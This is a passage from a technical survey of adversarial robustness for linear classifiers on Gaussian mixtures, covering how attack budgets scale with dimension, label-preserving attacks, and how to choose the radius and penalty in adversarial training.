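for α up to 1/2. It rises from 15.9% at α = 0 to 24% at α = 1/4 and 50% at α = 1/2. (The paper's own expression omits the square root, but its general theorem requires it.) The best defence here is to ignore the features with the strongest signal, since the attacker can erase them most cheaply, and to apply truncation to the others.

These classifiers use the true class means, which in practice have to be learned. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines truncation with adversarial training and proves that, for Gaussian clouds with independent features, the gap to the lowest possible robust error vanishes as d grows. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2024) proves for any data distribution that the robust error of a trained truncated classifier approaches that of the best one as n grows.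 The bound on the difference contains the term

√( d ln(e n [C(d,2m) + C(d,2)] / d) / n ),

where C(d,j) is the number of ways to choose j features out of d. The logarithm is at least of order m ln(d/m), so n must grow faster than d for the bound to be useful. In the proportional limit it guarantees nothing, even for an attacker who can change only one feature.

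## When the attack also changes the right answer

When the inputs form one cluster per label, the attack can also be scaled to the distance between the clusters, which is the basis for Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's budget. For dense problems, this gives the same power of d as comparing the margin with the shift, but in other problems the two can differ. An attack scaled to this distance can also change an input's correct label, which makes it unclear whether the classifier is at fault.

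### Moving the class means

Let the two labels be equally common, and let the clouds be Gaussian with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. As before, a linear classifier then has

robust accuracy = Φ( (⟨w,μ⟩ − ε‖w‖_{q*}) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

Robust accuracy falls to 50% at ε = ⟨w,μ⟩/‖w‖_{q*}, which is at most ‖μ‖_q by Hölder's inequality. Therefore, no linear classifier can beat guessing once the budget reaches ‖μ‖_q.

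The limit applies to nonlinear classifiers too. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, consider any mean μ′ with ‖μ′ − μ‖_q ≤ ε. An attacker can add μ′ − μ to every positive input and subtract it from every negative one, which moves the centres of the two classes to μ′ and −μ′. The robust error of any classifier on the original data is therefore at least its ordinary error on the moved data. If ε is at least ‖μ‖_q, the attacker can choose μ′ = 0, and the robust error is at least one half.

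Below ‖μ‖_q, some classifier always does better than guessing. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, bound the error of all classifiers by the cost of transporting one class onto the other, and show that a linear classifier attains the bound for Gaussian data. In the simplified form that Dan and colleagues give, one looks for the vector z with ‖z‖_q ≤ ε that minimises

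(μ − z)ᵀ Σ^{−1} (μ − z).

The best weights are w = Σ^{−1}(μ − z), and the lowest robust error is Φ(−r), where r² is the minimum. If ε is below ‖μ‖_q, z cannot equal μ, so r is positive and the error is below one half.

For Σ = I, the attack norm determines what happens to μ:

- Against ℓ_2 attacks, μ − z is a shortened copy of μ, so the best direction does not change.
- Against ℓ_∞ attacks, every entry of μ moves toward zero by ε and stops there. The classifier ignores features whose class means the attacker can cancel.
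- Against ℓ_1 attacks, the largest entries are cut to a common level, so that no single feature has too much influence.

For ℓ_2 attacks and a general Σ, the best weights are (Σ + λI)^{−1}μ, where λ ≥ 0 solves

λ ‖(Σ + λI)^{−1}μ‖_2 = ε.

As λ grows, the left side rises toward ‖μ‖_2 without reaching it, so a solution exists only if ε < ‖μ‖_2.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) studies a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, under this assumption. The model is given labelled examples of a new task and then classifies an attacked input. After adversarial training on many such tasks, its error on a new one approaches the lowest possible robust error. Kumano writes the ℓ_2 radius as ε√d and assumes that it is below ‖μ‖_2, so that the attacker cannot cancel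 the mean. Then ε must shrink like 1/√d if the mean has a fixed length, but it can stay constant if every entry of the mean has a fixed size. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either scaling, since the constants in its error bound may depend on d.

### When the mean gives the same rate

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi set ε = ε₀‖μ‖_q with ε₀ constant, and keep the length of μ comparable to the noise. If μ has length V and d entries of equal size, each entry is V/√d in absolute value, and therefore

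‖μ‖_q = V d^{1/q − 1/2}.

This is the critical rate for dense weights under the unit-variance convention. With V = 2 and 10,000 features, no classifier beats guessing when the ℓ_∞ radius is 0.02. The exponents agree because cancelling a dense mean and cancelling a typical score both require changing every feature by order 1/√d.

At q = 1, the radii from the two arguments can differ by a factor of about √(ln d). If the entries of μ are Gaussian, ‖μ‖_1 grows like √d, but a classifier with w = μ tolerates perturbations only up to about √(d/ln d) because the attacker can exploit its largest weight. The best classifier avoids this loss by capping its weights.

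The 1/√d rate also depends on the mean having a fixed length. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) instead uses a mean with length of order √d, so its entries keep a constant size as d grows, and the ℓ_∞ budget can too. According to Dan and colleagues, the noise in that model has a standard deviation σ of at most d^{1/4}/32. When σ grows at that rate, the budget measured in standard deviations shrinks like d^{−1/4}, more slowly than 1/√d, because the distance between the class means grows faster than σ.

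The classifier in that paper uses the average of y_i x_i over the training examples as its weights. One example is enough for good ordinary accuracy, but robustness to ℓ_∞ attacks takes many more. This follows from the formula for robust accuracy. Suppose every entry of μ is 1 or −1. Averaging n examples leaves noise of size σ/√n in each weight, and when this noise is larger than 1, ‖w‖_1 is about 0.8dσ/√n while ⟨w,μ⟩ is about d. Robust accuracy then falls to 50% at a radius of about 1.25√n/σ. If σ grows like d^{1/4}, keeping this radius constant requires n to grow like √d. Kumano proves the same gap for the transformer, which needs one example as input for ordinary accuracy and of order √d for robust accuracy.

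### When the mean is sparse

The two arguments give different answers when only a few features are informative. Suppose Σ = I and μ = e₁, the vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, so that only the first feature is informative. An ℓ_∞ attacker needs a budget of ‖μ‖_∞ = 1 to cancel the mean, however many other features there are. A classifier that uses only the first feature has a robust accuracy of Φ(1 − ε), which is above 50% for ε < 1.

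A classifier that learns its weights by averaging does much worse. With n = d = 10,000, the average of y_i x_i has a first entry of about 1, and each of the other 9,999 entries is noise with standard deviation 0.01. The absolute values of the noise entries add up to about 80, so the ℓ_1 norm of the weights is about 81. Robust accuracy falls to 50% at a radius of 1/81, or about 0.012. This is close to 1/√d = 0.01 and far below ‖μ‖_∞ = 1. To keep robust accuracy above 50% up to a radius of 0.5, the averaging classifier would need about 64 million examples.

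The training data contain enough information for a better classifier. Dan and colleagues estimate the mean and covariance from these data and insert them into the formula for the best weights. If the covariance is known to be the identity, this moves every entry of the estimated mean toward zero by ε. The table gives typical robust accuracies for the three classifiers.

| ℓ_∞ radius | First feature only | Average | Average with entries reduced by ε |
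|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 55% | 78% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 82% | under 0.0001% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 69% | practically 0% | 69% |

At a radius of 0.1, the reduction is ten times the standard deviation of the noise and removes all the noise. The last column therefore rises at first, even though the attack gets stronger.

A budget of ε₀‖μ‖_q thus suits classifiers that find the sparse signal but is far too large for those that spread noise over all features. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi avoid this problem in their main formulas by assuming that the mean is dense, with the entries of √d μ converging in distribution to a fixed limit with finite moments as d grows.

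Dan and colleagues compare a dense and a sparse mean. Both have length 6, so the two problems are equally easy without an attack. The attacker has an ℓ_∞ budget of 6/√d. If the mean has equal entries, the attacker can cancel it, and the lowest possible robust error is 50%. If the mean has a single non-zero entry, the lowest possible robust error is Φ(−6 + 6/√d), or about 1.4 in a billion at d = 10,000.

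Even with unlimited data, averaging does not always give the most robust classifier. It converges to w = μ, which for Σ = I is optimal without an attack but generally not against an ℓ_∞ attacker. Dan and colleagues simulated this with 50 features, a budget of 0.1 and a mean of (r + 0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1). As n grew to 12,800, the excess error levelled off above zero for averaging but not for their own method. For r = 1, the formula gives averaging a limiting robust error of 19.9%, compared with the lowest possible error of 15.9%.

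*A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2024) proves a general lower bound on the sum of a predictor's ordinary and adversarial errors. In a closing example with linear regression and uncorrelated features, Bahmani concludes that robustness to ℓ_∞ attacks cannot be guaranteed above a radius of order 1/√d. This conclusion holds only for dense weights. The calculation takes the largest value of ‖w‖_2²/‖w‖_1² to be 1/d, but that is the smallest value. The largest is 1, reached by any weight vector with one non-zero entry.

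### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

An attacker who cancels the class means succeeds by changing the right answer. With Σ = I, the probability that an input x has the label +1 is 1/(1 + e^{−2⟨μ,x⟩}), and moving x by −μ lowers ⟨μ,x⟩ by ‖μ‖_2². The attacked input may then be more typical of the other class, but the changed prediction still counts as a mistake in the robust error. If the true rule is noise-free, a classifier identical to it labels every input correctly, including the attacked ones, yet has a robust error of 50% at its critical radius.

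The label-preserving attacks that Vilucchio and colleagues call "consistent" avoid this problem. Let v be the weights of the true rule, scaled to length √d. These attacks leave the true score unchanged, so the perturbation δ satisfies ⟨v,δ⟩ = 0 and the attacker can move the input only parallel to the true decision boundary.

This changes the dual norm in the condition for a successful attack. For any number ν, a label-preserving perturbation satisfies

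⟨w,δ⟩ = ⟨w − νv, δ⟩ ≤ ε ‖w − νv‖_{q*}.

The bound holds for every ν, including the one that makes the right side smallest. Define

D_{q*}(w) = min over ν of ‖w − νv‖_{q*},

which is the distance from w to the line through the origin and v, measured in the dual norm. A successful label-preserving attack then exists if and only if

ε D_{q*}(w) ≥ |⟨w,x⟩|.

To see that the attacker can reach this bound, take q strictly between 1 and ∞, and let u = w − νv be the difference at the best ν. The strongest unrestricted attack on the weights u has entries proportional to sign(u_i)|u_i|^{q*−1}. At the minimum, the derivative of Σ|w_i − νv_i|^{q*} with respect to ν is zero, which means that

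Σ v_i sign(u_i)|u_i|^{q*−1} = 0.

So this attack already satisfies ⟨v,δ⟩ = 0. Vilucchio and colleagues instead introduce a multiplier for the constraint and swap the order of minimisation and maximisation. This approach also covers the extreme norms.

In the earlier example, the weights w = (4, −2, 2, 1) give the input x = (0.6, 0.5, −0.1, 0.6) a score of 1.8. Suppose the true weights are v = (1, −1, 1, 1), which give x a true score of 0.6.

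| Attack norm | Smallest unrestricted attack | Smallest label-preserving attack | A label-preserving perturbation of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_1 | 0.45 | 1.20 | (−0.6, 0, 0, 0.6) |
| ℓ_2 | 0.36 | 0.83 | (−0.663, −0.095, 0.095, 0.474) |
| ℓ_∞ | 0.20 | 0.60 | (−0.6, 0, 0, 0.6) |

The classifier gives the first feature four times the weight of the last, but the true rule weights them equally. Lowering the first feature by 0.6 and raising the last by 0.6 therefore leaves the true score at 0.6 and brings the classifier's score to zero.

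The same restriction barely affects the averaging classifier with the sparse mean μ = e₁. A label-preserving attacker cannot change the first feature, so the dual norm falls only from about 81 to 80, and accuracy still drops to 50% near a radius of 0.012. The right answer has not changed, so the classifier is at fault. By contrast, no label-preserving attack succeeds at any radius against a classifier with w = μ.

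### The exponent stays and the constant falls

For Gaussian inputs, the probability that a successful label-preserving attack exists is

2Φ( ε D_{q*}(w) / √(wᵀΣw) ) − 1.

This is the formula for the flip fraction with D_{q*}(w) in place of ‖w‖_{q*}. If R is the ratio of D_{q*}(w) to ‖w‖_{q*}, the restriction has the same effect as multiplying the attacker's budget by R. Vilucchio and colleagues show that, for noise-free labels, the label-preserving robust error at radius ε equals the ordinary robust error at radius Rε. They also prove that the label-preserving error at ε is at least R times the ordinary robust error at ε.

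For trained classifiers in the proportional limit, they describe the weights by two numbers, τ = ‖w‖_2²/d and m = ⟨v,w⟩/d. If training uses an ℓ_2 penalty and either no attack or an ℓ_2 attack, the learned weights behave like

w_i = m v_i + √(τ − m²) ξ_i,

where the ξ_i are independent standard Gaussian variables. Subtracting νv leaves a vector whose entries have mean square (m − ν)² + τ − m². This is smallest at ν = m, where only the noise remains. Under the unit-length convention, the two shifts are therefore

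c ε̃ √τ for an unrestricted attack,

c ε̃ √(τ − m²) for a label-preserving attack,

with the same constant c as for random Gaussian weights. The first expression assumes that the true weights also look like Gaussian draws, as a random direction does.

Both shifts contain the same rescaled radius ε̃ = ε d^{1/q*}, so restricting the attack to label-preserving perturbations does not change the critical scaling unless the classifier matches the true rule exactly. The restriction multiplies the shift by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ = m/√τ is the correlation between the learned and true scores. For ρ = 0.8 the factor is 0.6. At the ℓ_2 radius where an unrestricted attack raises the robust error to 54%, the label-preserving robust error is 39%.

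The rescaled radius at which a label-preserving ℓ_2 attack can flip half of all predictions is

ε̃ = 0.674 / √(1 − ρ²).

This is 0.674 for a classifier unrelated to the true rule, 0.78 at ρ = 0.5, 1.12 at ρ = 0.8 and 1.55 at ρ = 0.9. It equals 1 at ρ = 0.74. Vilucchio and colleagues' rule of thumb, that an ε̃ of about 1 flips half the labels, therefore fits a moderately accurate classifier but not every classifier. They take it from a plot of errors for a classifier trained on as many examples as features, so training produced the classifier's correlation with the true rule. The threshold also depends on which error is plotted. At ρ = 0.74, the label-preserving robust error reaches 50% at ε̃ = 0.84, because it includes inputs that the classifier mislabels without an attack.

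Further simulations, again with ρ = 0.5, tested the probability formula for different attack norms. The true rule in these tests uses only the first feature, so the attacker may change every feature except that one. With ten features and the unit-length convention, attacks with a larger q succeed more often at the same unscaled ε. According to the formula, an ℓ_2 attack flips half of the predictions at ε = 0.25, while an ℓ_∞ attack does so at ε = 0.08 if the classifier spreads its remaining weight evenly over the other nine features.

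The simulated frequencies follow the theoretical curves. The appendix gives 1,000 inputs per setting and the caption gives 10,000, but even with 1,000 the standard error of each frequency is below 1.6 percentage points.

### Why some vulnerability always remains

Vilucchio and colleagues call label-preserving attacks an "irreducible" statistical phenomenon. They give two reasons why a trained classifier does not match the true rule. First, the training method may be worse than the best available one, which better tuning can fix. Second, even the best possible estimator has only finitely many examples per feature. If the true weights come from a continuous distribution, this estimator's correlation with the true rule stays below 1 at every fixed ratio n/d, so the probability of a successful label-preserving attack stays above zero.

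The word "irreducible" can suggest more than this. The vulnerability never disappears at a fixed n/d, but it can become as small as one likes as n/d grows. For noise-free labels, the classifier's ordinary error is the angle between w and v divided by π, and √(1 − ρ²) is the sine of that angle. When the error is small, the fraction of predictions that a label-preserving attack can flip is therefore about

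2.5 c ε̃ × ordinary error.

A classifier that mislabels 1% of inputs is vulnerable on about 2.5% of inputs to a label-preserving ℓ_2 attack with ε̃ = 1. The ordinary error of the best estimator falls in proportion to d/n, so this vulnerability does too.

By contrast, no amount of data can bring the usual robust error close to zero, because at the same radius an unrestricted attacker can flip 68% of even the true rule's predictions. This explains why, in the experiments of Vilucchio and colleagues, the two errors start at the same value when data are scarce, but the label-preserving error falls faster as n/d increases.

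The result also depends on the true weights having a continuous distribution. If they can take only a few values, or if most of them are zero, some estimators can recover them exactly once n/d passes a threshold, and then no label-preserving attack exists.

For a classifier with a fixed error, the attack needed to flip a given share of predictions still shrinks relative to the input as the dimension grows. At 1% error, a label-preserving ℓ_2 attack needs ε̃ of about 21 to flip half of the predictions, which is a fifth of the input's length at d = 10,000 but only 2% at d = 1,000,000.

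### Keeping the label without keeping the score

Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the true score exactly unchanged is a stricter requirement than leaving the true label unchanged. An attacker who only has to keep the label could also move the input toward the true boundary without crossing it. The errors they report are therefore lower bounds on the error such an attacker can cause, and the usual robust error is an upper bound.

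The gap between these bounds can be large. For an ℓ_2 attack and noise-free labels, only the input's position in the plane spanned by w and v matters. In that plane, the learned and true boundaries are two lines through the origin, and the inputs that the classifier mislabels fill two wedges between them. To turn a correct prediction into an error without changing the true label, the attacker must move the input into the wedge on the same side of the true boundary as the original input.

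If the classifier is very accurate, the wedges are thin, but being thin does not make them hard to reach. For about half of the inputs, the nearest point on the learned boundary lies on the edge of the right wedge, so keeping the label costs the attacker nothing. For the other half, the nearest point of the wedge is its tip at the origin. As the ordinary error goes to zero, the fraction of predictions that the attacker can flip approaches

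½ (2Φ(ε̃) − 1) + ½ (1 − e^{−ε̃²/2}),

which is 54% at ε̃ = 1. The table compares the three attackers at this radius.

| Ordinary error of the classifier | Flipped with the true score unchanged | Flipped with the true label unchanged | Flipped without restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 61.4% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| 14.4% | 33.7% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 68.3% |

For an accurate classifier, the choice of restriction thus matters more than the size of the classifier's mistakes. An attacker who has to preserve only the label succeeds by moving inputs into a narrow strip where the true score is almost zero. People asked to label such inputs might well disagree, which is a reason to exclude these attacks. But requiring the score to stay exactly the same also excludes attacks that change it negligibly. For future work, Vilucchio and colleagues suggest letting the attacker change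 the true score by less than a fixed tolerance.

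## Choosing the radius in adversarial training

Adversarial training also requires choosing a radius. It simulates an attack of that size on every training example and fits the weights to the attacked examples. The best training radius is often larger than the real attacker's budget, but it must follow the critical scaling. If it scales as a smaller power of d, the simulated attacks have no effect in the limit, and if it scales as a larger power, training produces no classifier.

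### The training objective

Ordinary training minimises the average of a loss ℓ(y⟨w,x⟩) over the n training examples. The loss is a convex, decreasing function of the score times the label. Common choices are the logistic loss, ℓ(t) = ln(1 + e^{−t}), and the hinge loss, ℓ(t) = max(1 − t, 0). Adversarial training replaces each term with its largest value under an allowed attack:

minimise (1/n) Σ_i max { ℓ(y_i⟨w, x_i + δ_i⟩) : ‖δ_i‖_q ≤ ε }.

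Since ℓ is decreasing, the worst perturbation is the one that lowers y_i⟨w,x_i⟩ the most, and the most it can do is subtract the shift. The objective therefore becomes

minimise (1/n) Σ_i ℓ( y_i⟨w,x_i⟩ − ε‖w‖_{q*} ).

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi begin their analysis with this reduction, as do Taheri and colleagues. The resulting objective contains no simulated attack. It is also convex, because ℓ is convex and decreasing and its argument is concave in w. Gradient descent can therefore find a global minimum.

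The radius now multiplies a penalty on the dual norm of the weights, but the penalty sits inside the loss. For small ℓ_∞ radii, Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_{\infty}$-Perturbation*, expand the objective as

average loss + ε‖w‖_1 × (average of |ℓ′|) + smaller terms.

The strength of the penalty thus depends on the slope of the loss at the training examples. With logistic loss, the slope is close to zero for an example classified correctly by a large margin. The penalty therefore weakens as the classifier fits its training data, whereas an ordinary penalty added outside the loss keeps its full strength.

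### When the radius is too small

Suppose the objective also contains a ridge penalty λ‖w‖_2², which keeps the weights from growing without limit. Let w_0 be the solution without simulated attacks and w_ε the solution with them. The slopes of the logistic and hinge losses never exceed 1 in absolute value, so the attack raises the objective at w_0 by at most ε‖w_0‖_{q*}. It cannot lower the objective anywhere. The ridge penalty makes the unattacked objective rise by at least λ‖w − w_0‖_2² as one moves from w_0 to w. Combining these facts gives

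‖w_ε − w_0‖_2² ≤ ε‖w_0‖_{q*} / λ.

With features of variance 1 and n proportional to d, w_0 has length of order 1, and if it is dense, its dual norm is of order d^{1/2 − 1/q}. The right side then goes to zero whenever ε is of smaller order than the critical rate d^{1/q − 1/2}. In the limit, adversarial training then returns the same classifier as ordinary training.

How the training radius should scale with d depends on the norm of the simulated attack, which may differ from the norm the real attacker uses. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro therefore give the training radius its own power of d. For example, someone who trains against ℓ_2 attacks and tests against ℓ_∞ attacks has to rescale the two radii differently.

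### When the radius is too large

At the other extreme, the best weights are all zero. The radius at which this happens depends on the training data only through the average

g = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i,

whose entries are the weights of the averaging classifier discussed earlier. For any convex, decreasing loss with a negative slope at zero, w = 0 is optimal exactly when

ε ≥ ‖g‖_q.

To prove this, first use convexity. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the losses is at least the loss at the average argument:

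(1/n) Σ_i ℓ( y_i⟨w,x_i⟩ − ε‖w‖_{q*} ) ≥ ℓ( ⟨g,w⟩ − ε‖w‖_{q*} ).

By Hölder's inequality, ⟨g,w⟩ is at most ‖g‖_q ‖w‖_{q*}, so the argument on the right is zero or negative if ε ≥ ‖g‖_q. Since ℓ is decreasing, no w then has a lower objective than ℓ(0). The zero vector attains ℓ(0), so it is optimal.

Now suppose ε < ‖g‖_q. There is a direction v with ‖v‖_{q*} = 1 and ⟨g,v⟩ = ‖g‖_q. Moving from zero along v changes the objective at the rate ℓ′(0)(‖g‖_q − ε), which is negative, so zero is not optimal. A ridge penalty does not affect the threshold, because its slope at zero is zero.

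The threshold is a finite-sample version of a limit from the Gaussian mixture model, where no classifier beats guessing once ε reaches ‖μ‖_q.

For the mixture with uncorrelated features of variance 1, every y_i x_i is μ plus standard Gaussian noise, so g is μ plus noise of size 1/√n per entry. If μ has length V, then

‖g‖_2 ≈ √(V² + d/n).

The radius above which training returns the zero classifier is constant in the proportional limit, consistent with the critical ℓ_2 scaling. With V = 1 and n = 2d, it is 1.22. Between radii of 1 and 1.22, training still returns a non-zero classifier, although no classifier could do better than guessing against an attack of that size. This gap arises because noise in the training examples makes the two classes look further apart than they are.

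For ℓ_∞ the threshold is the largest entry of g. If the entries of μ are Gaussian with variance V²/d, the entries of g are Gaussian with variance V²/d + 1/n, and

‖g‖_∞ ≈ √(2 ln d) × √(V² + d/n) / √d.

This exceeds the critical rate 1/√d by a factor of √(2 ln d). With V = 1 and n = 2d, the threshold for the rescaled radius ε̃ = ε√d is typically 3.3 at d = 100, 4.9 at d = 10,000 and 6.1 at d = 1,000,000. For a fixed ε̃, the weights therefore stop being exactly zero once d is large enough. The same logarithm affects Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's scaling. They generally set ε proportional to ‖μ‖_∞, but in their ℓ_∞ simulations they use a constant divided by √d because the means are Gaussian.

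Jensen's inequality also restricts the weights just below the threshold. Any w that does better than zero must satisfy

⟨g,w⟩ > ε‖w‖_{q*}.

For ℓ_2, this means that the cosine of the angle between w and g exceeds ε/‖g‖_2. As the radius approaches the threshold, w must therefore align with g, and training reduces to averaging. For ℓ_∞, a weighted average of the entries of |g| must exceed ε, so near the threshold almost all the weight must go to the feature with the largest entry.

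### Robust separability

Between radii with no effect and radii that leave no classifier, the behaviour of training depends on whether a linear classifier can get every training example right under attack. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi call the data robustly separable if some w satisfies

y_i⟨w,x_i⟩ > ε‖w‖_{q*} for every i,

or in other words, if some flat boundary has all the examples on the correct side and further than ε away in the ℓ_q norm. Without a ridge penalty, multiplying such a w by ever larger numbers drives the logistic loss to zero, so the weights grow forever. Their direction still converges under gradient descent, to that of the shortest w with y_i⟨w,x_i⟩ − ε‖w‖_{q*} ≥ 1 for every i.

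As mentioned at the outset, separability has a sharp threshold in n/d. For ℓ_2 attacks and features of variance 1, the formula that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi prove is equivalent to

threshold = max over c of (1 − c²) / E( (ε − cV + Z)_+² ),

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable, (t)_+ is t if t is positive and zero otherwise, and c is the cosine of the angle between w and μ. The denominator is the average squared amount by which examples fall short of the required margin. The numerator measures how much of the weight vector is perpendicular to μ and therefore free to fit the noise in the training examples. With fewer examples per feature, this free part can make up every shortfall.

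For V = 1, the threshold is 3.7 examples per feature without an attack and falls to 1.5 at radius 0.5, 0.72 at radius 1 and 0.24 at radius 2. With V = 0 and no attack, it is exactly 2, the classical result for random labels. For other norms, the threshold uses, in place of 1 − c², a more general measure of how well weights with a bounded dual norm can fit noise. Taheri and colleagues conjecture that a similar threshold exists when a linear rule generates the labels.

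Together with the zero-solution threshold, this divides the radii into three ranges. With 1.5 examples per feature and V = 1, the training data are robustly separable up to an ℓ_2 radius of about 0.5, training has a finite non-zero solution from there to 1.29, and the solution is zero above that. Neither threshold depends on d. If the radius scaled as any other power of d, training would be in the first or last range for all large enough d, whatever the constant.

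### Why ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ training differ

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi's formulas closely match their simulations at d = 400, which were averaged over 100 trials and used the same radius for training and testing. For ℓ_2 attacks on separable data, the radius had no effect on ordinary accuracy. This follows from the constraint above, which becomes L(m − ε) ≥ 1 when w has length L and its direction has smallest margin m on the training data. The shortest w is then the one with the largest m, whatever ε is, so ℓ_2 adversarial training finds the same boundary as training without an attack.

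On non-separable data, a larger ℓ_2 radius improved ordinary accuracy at every n/d tested. The bound on the angle between w and g explains the improvement near the zero-solution threshold, where training approaches averaging. When the entries of μ are Gaussian, as in these simulations, g is the best available estimate of the direction of μ, and no other direction gives higher expected accuracy. At V = 1 and n = 2d, averaging classifies 79% of inputs correctly, compared with 84% for a classifier that uses the true μ.

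ℓ_∞ training lowered ordinary accuracy on separable data. On other data, accuracy first rose with the radius and then fell, with a turning point that depended on n/d. The fall is unsurprising, since the weights must eventually concentrate on a single feature. With 400 features and 800 examples, that feature alone would classify only about 55% of inputs correctly.

More surprisingly, for ℓ_∞ attacks and some values of n/d, robust accuracy fell and then rose as the radius used for both training and testing grew. A stronger attacker cannot make a given classifier more accurate, so the improvement must come from training. Suppose that training and testing at radius 2 gives higher robust accuracy than training and testing at radius 1. The classifier trained at radius 2 is at least as accurate against attacks of radius 1 as against attacks of radius 2, so it also beats the classifier trained at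 radius 1 when both face attacks of radius 1. Therefore, where robust accuracy rises with the radius, it is better to train with a larger radius than the attacker's.

### Training against a stronger attack than expected

In the simulations with 200 features described earlier, Taheri and colleagues varied the training and test radii separately, using the hinge loss and a very small ridge penalty on mixtures with uncorrelated features. For ℓ_∞ attacks with rescaled test radii of 0.5 and 0.9, the best training radius was typically larger than the test radius, and it grew as n/d fell. Their limiting formulas show the same pattern, so it is not due to chance differences between runs.

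A likely reason is that a classifier has larger margins on its training examples than on new inputs. For the averaging classifier with V = 1 and n = 2d, the average signed margin is 1.22 standard deviations on the training examples but 0.82 on new inputs. A simulated attack therefore needs a larger radius than the real attack to affect the training examples as much as the real attack affects new inputs. The difference in margins shrinks as n/d grows, which fits the trend in the best radius.

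For ℓ_2 attacks on uncorrelated features, the robust accuracy in the mixture is Φ(cV − ε), where ε is the test radius and c is again the cosine between w and μ. The training radius affects only c, so the training radius that maximises c is best for every test radius, including zero. Taheri and colleagues make the same observation in terms of their summary statistics. They also prove that, with V = 1, any ℓ_2 training radius between 0 and 1 leads to the lowest possible robust error as n/d goes to infinity.

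At very small n/d, the radius used in ℓ_∞ training hardly affected the ordinary error. At intermediate ratios, adversarial training reduced the ordinary error, but with abundant data it increased the error.

*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a general bound, which guarantees robustness on new data only when the budget is larger in training than in testing. The supporting experiment is less convincing because it never varies the training radius. It fixes the radius at 8/255 of the pixel range when training a neural network and tests several methods against weaker attacks. The paper's method does best, but this doesn't show that a larger training radius is needed.

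Raising the radius can also make a neural network learn to resist the crude attack simulated in training but not a stronger one. *SORA* (2026) compares four fast training methods, which simulate attacks with very few gradient steps, on CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs. At a radius of 4/255, all four keep between 61% and 67% accuracy under a ten-step attack. At 16/255, two of them fall to 9% and 0%, although they still classify 84% and 75% of unattacked images correctly. Linear classifiers cannot fail in this way, because the attack simulated in training is already the worst possible one at that radius.

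A single radius may also be wrong for both classes. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) studies ℓ_∞ training when one label is K times as common as the other. In its model, the scores of the two classes centre on A‖w‖_1 and −A‖w‖_1 with noise of standard deviation σ, and the classifier may add a constant b to the score. If both classes have the same radius ε, the formula for the best constant reduces to

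b = σ² ln K / ( 2(A − ε)‖w‖_1 ).

Training therefore moves the boundary toward the rare class, and further as ε approaches A. With K = 10 and class centres three standard deviations from zero, b is 0.58σ when the shift is σ and 1.15σ when the shift is 2σ. The paper removes this bias by giving the rare class a larger radius than the common one. In the same example, shifts of 0.5σ for the common class and 1.72σ for the rare class make b = 0 optimal. The two radii then differ by 1.22σ/‖w‖_1, which is of order 1/√d for dense weights of length 1.

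### Adding a dual-norm penalty

The penalty inside the loss fades as the classifier fits the training examples, so one can add a second penalty outside the loss. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues studied which kind works best by combining adversarial training with the penalty λ Σ|w_i|^r and choosing the best λ for each r.

The experiment with a rescaled ℓ_∞ radius of 0.2 mentioned earlier compared ℓ_r penalties with r = 1, 2 and 3. With few examples per feature, r = 1, which penalizes the dual norm, gave the lowest robust error. Its advantage came from the boundary error, which approached zero with n/d only when r = 1. An ℓ_1 penalty produces sparse weights, and a sparse classifier has a larger critical ℓ_∞ radius than a dense one. However, a vanishing boundary error has limited value when data are this scarce, because the ordinary error is then close to one half.

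With as many examples as features and no attack, the best penalty was r = 2, as expected for Gaussian data. As the radius grew, the best r moved smoothly from 2 to 1, so values between 1 and 2 were best at intermediate radii. When both radius and sample size were varied, r = 1 outperformed r = 2 where attacks were strong and data scarce.

They found the same pattern for ellipsoidal attacks, for which the dual norm is again a weighted Euclidean norm. Penalising it gave the lowest robust error, and its lead over other penalties grew with the radius. A general bound in the same paper suggests why. The gap between robust error on training data and on new data has one term that does not depend on the attack and another proportional to

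ε × (largest dual norm that the penalty allows) / √n.

The second term matters more as ε grows, and a dual-norm penalty controls it directly. An upper bound like this one cannot establish which penalty is best, but the exact calculations support the same conclusion. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro note that a dual-norm penalty should also help against label-preserving attacks, because the dual norm is an upper bound on the distance D_{q*}(w) that determines whether those attacks succeed.

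### A critical rate in the number of examples

Xie and Huo instead study how well adversarial training recovers the true weights, and in particular whether it sets irrelevant weights to exactly zero. They keep the number of features fixed, let n go to infinity, and set the ℓ_∞ training radius to η/n^γ for positive constants η and γ.

The critical exponent is γ = 1/2. Random variation in the training data causes errors of order 1/√n in the estimated weights, while the simulated attack shifts the weights by order ε.

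- If γ is above 1/2, the pull is negligible and the estimates have the same limiting distribution as without an attack.
- If γ equals 1/2, the pull and the random errors are of the same order. The relevant weights acquire a bias, and irrelevant ones are exactly zero with positive probability.
- If γ is below 1/2, the pull dominates, and the error shrinks only like n^{−γ}.

Exact zeros occur only for ℓ_∞ attacks, because the ℓ_1 norm has a kink at zero. For linear regression with independent features of variance 1 and Gaussian noise, their limiting formula gives the probability that an irrelevant weight is zero at γ = 1/2 as

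2Φ(0.8η) − 1,

or 57.5% at η = 1 and 89% at η = 2. The noise level cancels, so one can choose η without knowing it.

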